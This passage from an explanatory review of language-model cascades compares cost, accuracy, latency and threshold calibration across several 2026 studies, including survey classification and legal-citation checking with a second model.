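| this-that-model-1.0, Gemma 4 31B | 74.1% | 74.0% | 94% | 0.97 |
| Nimble-9B, Jev | 73.2% | 73.2% | 86% | 7.55 |

The first two cascades save more than half of the cost. Their first models have about 2 billion parameters and were trained partly on examples from this task. On the business decisions, which were new to it, this-that-model-1.0 escalated almost everything. Fine-tuning therefore seems to help a cascade by making the small model right more often and confident in more of its answers. The Nimble-9B cascades cost more than the second model alone because Nimble-9B is expensive to run.

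These costs apply only if every GPU is fully occupied. As with random mixing, the saving disappears if the company rents a GPU all month for the second model.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tested a cascade with a frontier model as the second stage. Jev picked the better of two answers, and when its probability for that pick was below 0.9, a threshold fixed before the test, the request went to GPT-6 Astra. Over 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7) and cost 41% as much. The cascade can be more accurate because Jev and GPT-6 Astra make different mistakes.

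Most of those pairs were ordinary preference judgments. On the 270 that required checking whether an answer was correct, the program escalated 65% and saved only a third of the fee. A second test used 570 pairs from two new sets of this harder kind, with thresholds chosen on 100 labelled pairs from each. The cascade and GPT-6 Astra both scored 90.2%, but the cascade cost 25% less.

The study also confirms that choosing a threshold by its measured accuracy is risky. When the researchers repeatedly drew small calibration samples and accepted any threshold that seemed to lose at most two points, the true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of the draws. Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within two points reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels.

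A cascade speeds up only the requests that the small model answers itself. In a live run, the cascade's median response took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 Astra alone, but the slowest 5% of responses took over four seconds in both cases. A cascade like this would not meet a 200-millisecond limit.

The evidence against cascades comes from mathematics questions. Zellinger and Thomson placed each of their three non-reasoning models before Qwen3 235B in a cascade and set the thresholds on 250 questions. On another 250, Qwen3 alone generally had a lower expected cost than the cascades when an error cost more than about $0.10. However, the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3 alone at error costs of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at judging whether its own answers were right. It also graded all the answers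 in the study, which may have biased the results in its favor, although it saw the correct solutions when grading.

Differences in the quality of the small models' confidence estimates explain much of the disagreement between these studies. The models in the mathematics test wrote a solution and then estimated whether it was correct, which is difficult for a model that has just made a mistake. Decision models and fine-tuned classifiers directly return a probability for each option. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports an extreme case where small generative models' confidence was the same for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate the two.

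The studies also use different standards. A cascade that "matches" a larger model has usually matched it within a margin of error, and when errors are expensive, that margin matters more than the fee. In the test on 570 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −0.7 to 0.7 points, and the cascade saved 0.41 cents per pair. If the cascade is 0.7 points less accurate, the saving disappears once each error costs 59 cents. For the cascade in the first row of the table, the interval's lower end is −1.7 points and the saving is 0.018 cents per answer, so errors costing about one cent each could cancel it. That saving is 63%, but it is small in money because Gemma was already so cheap.

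Cascades are most useful when the larger model is expensive, errors do little harm and the volume is high. They also take work to build. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The published costs leave out developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell failed runs from successful ones.

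### A fine-tuned model with a general one in reserve

The second model in a cascade can be less accurate than the first. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) used models to sort answers to a Walmart survey into 16 topics. They trained RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier, on 21,000 labelled answers and used another 9,000 for validation. Each model then sorted 10,000 answers. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

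| Model | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 79 | $16 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 79 | $44 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96 | About $11,000 |

The labels would cost an estimated $11,000. If we treat F1 as accuracy, RoBERTa makes 1,700 fewer errors than zero-shot GPT-3.5 in 10,000 answers, so the labels cost about $6.50 per error avoided. Over a million answers, the same labels would avoid 170,000 errors at about 6.5 cents each. Fine-tuning can therefore pay off at higher volumes even if each error costs less. A better prompt, with 20 survey answers in each request, raised GPT-3.5's F1 to 83 and cut its bill by about 70%, but most of the gap with RoBERTa remained.

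Mathur and colleagues then sent the answers on which RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. F1 rose to 97.5, and GPT-3.5 cost 4.4% of what it would have cost to run on all the answers. If that means it was run on 4.4% of the answers, GPT-3.5 must have been about 34 points more accurate than RoBERTa on them (the 1.5-point gain in F1 divided by 0.044), although it was far less accurate overall. This is plausible, since a calibrated classifier is wrong more than half the time when its confidence is below 0.5. The gain is small and the study gives no confidence interval for it, but GPT-3.5 cost less than a dollar.

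*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) puts the models in the opposite order. On text in Indonesian regional languages, Jev answered first and passed its least certain decisions to a second model, in some cases a small local one fine-tuned for the task. Eight of nine such cascades were at least as accurate as the better of their two models. Cascades with a DeepSeek language model as the second model matched DeepSeek's accuracy with API fees 24% to 77% lower. A company that already runs a fine-tuned model can gain accuracy by putting Jev in front of it but won't save money, because it then pays for Jev on every request.

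### Asking for a second opinion

When errors have serious consequences, a cheap model can also check the answers of a more expensive one. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* on a legal task. The model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks which of five statements describes what a cited case decided, or answers that none does. Demir removed the correct statement from 31% of the 5,314 items.

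Used alone, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong statement on 18.4% of the items. Demir then accepted its answer only when pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, gave the same answer, and sent the other items to a person. Wrong picks fell to 9.4%, and the second model added about 1% to the cost, but the share of items sent to a person even though the correct statement was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

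By these figures, the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review (9.7 divided by 9.0). The true threshold is somewhat higher because the count leaves out reviews of items where the correct statement really was missing, which also take a lawyer's time. Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is, and so compared several ratios. At ten to one, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.
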